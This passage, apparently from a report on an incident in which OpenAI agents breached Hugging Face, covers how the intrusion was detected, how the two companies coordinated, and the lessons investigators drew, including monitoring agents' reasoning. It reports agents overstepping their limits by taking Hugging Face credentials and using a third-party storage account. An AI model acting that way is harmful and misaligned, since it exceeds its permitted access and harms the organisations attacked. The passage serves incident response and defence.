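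Accounts differ on which step failed at Hugging Face. noze says that nobody combined the separate signals while the attack was running. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that combining them revealed the compromise, and Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also credits the company's correlation system with detecting the attack. Most likely, software connected the signals but did not alert a person urgently enough. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

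The two companies nearly missed the connection between their cases. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from a third-party storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and reported that its investigation had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Neither company could have made this match from its own logs. A reviewer who shares exact identifiers with the other party early, even when there is no obvious link, may save days.

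### Lessons the investigators drew

Hugging Face mainly advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that runs on their own machines. This avoids refusals during the investigation and keeps stolen credentials from being sent to an outside model provider. Wijk and colleagues also ran into refusals until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters, which most victims won't have. Hugging Face also warns that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret", in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

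Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to analyze the evidence. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written better-calibrated reports. But nobody could have read this much evidence in six days, and the agents let them understand the incident far faster. Better prompts helped somewhat. They remain less sure of their conclusions than they would be about an incident small enough to examine by hand.

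The investigators also attribute much of the report's value to OpenAI's willingness to share broader data. They received the final data on their third visit, more than two weeks after the first, and substantially expanded and revised the report after each return. If they had published after the first two days, they would have relied on transcripts that OpenAI had picked for signs of intrusion. They recommend bringing in independent researchers early, while a company's own investigation is still under way.

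OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It plans to centralize incident response and monitor its agents' reasoning. It also ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products, which had not been used during the test, on some of the saved runs. OpenAI says the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiment preliminary, and it already knew which runs contained the attack.
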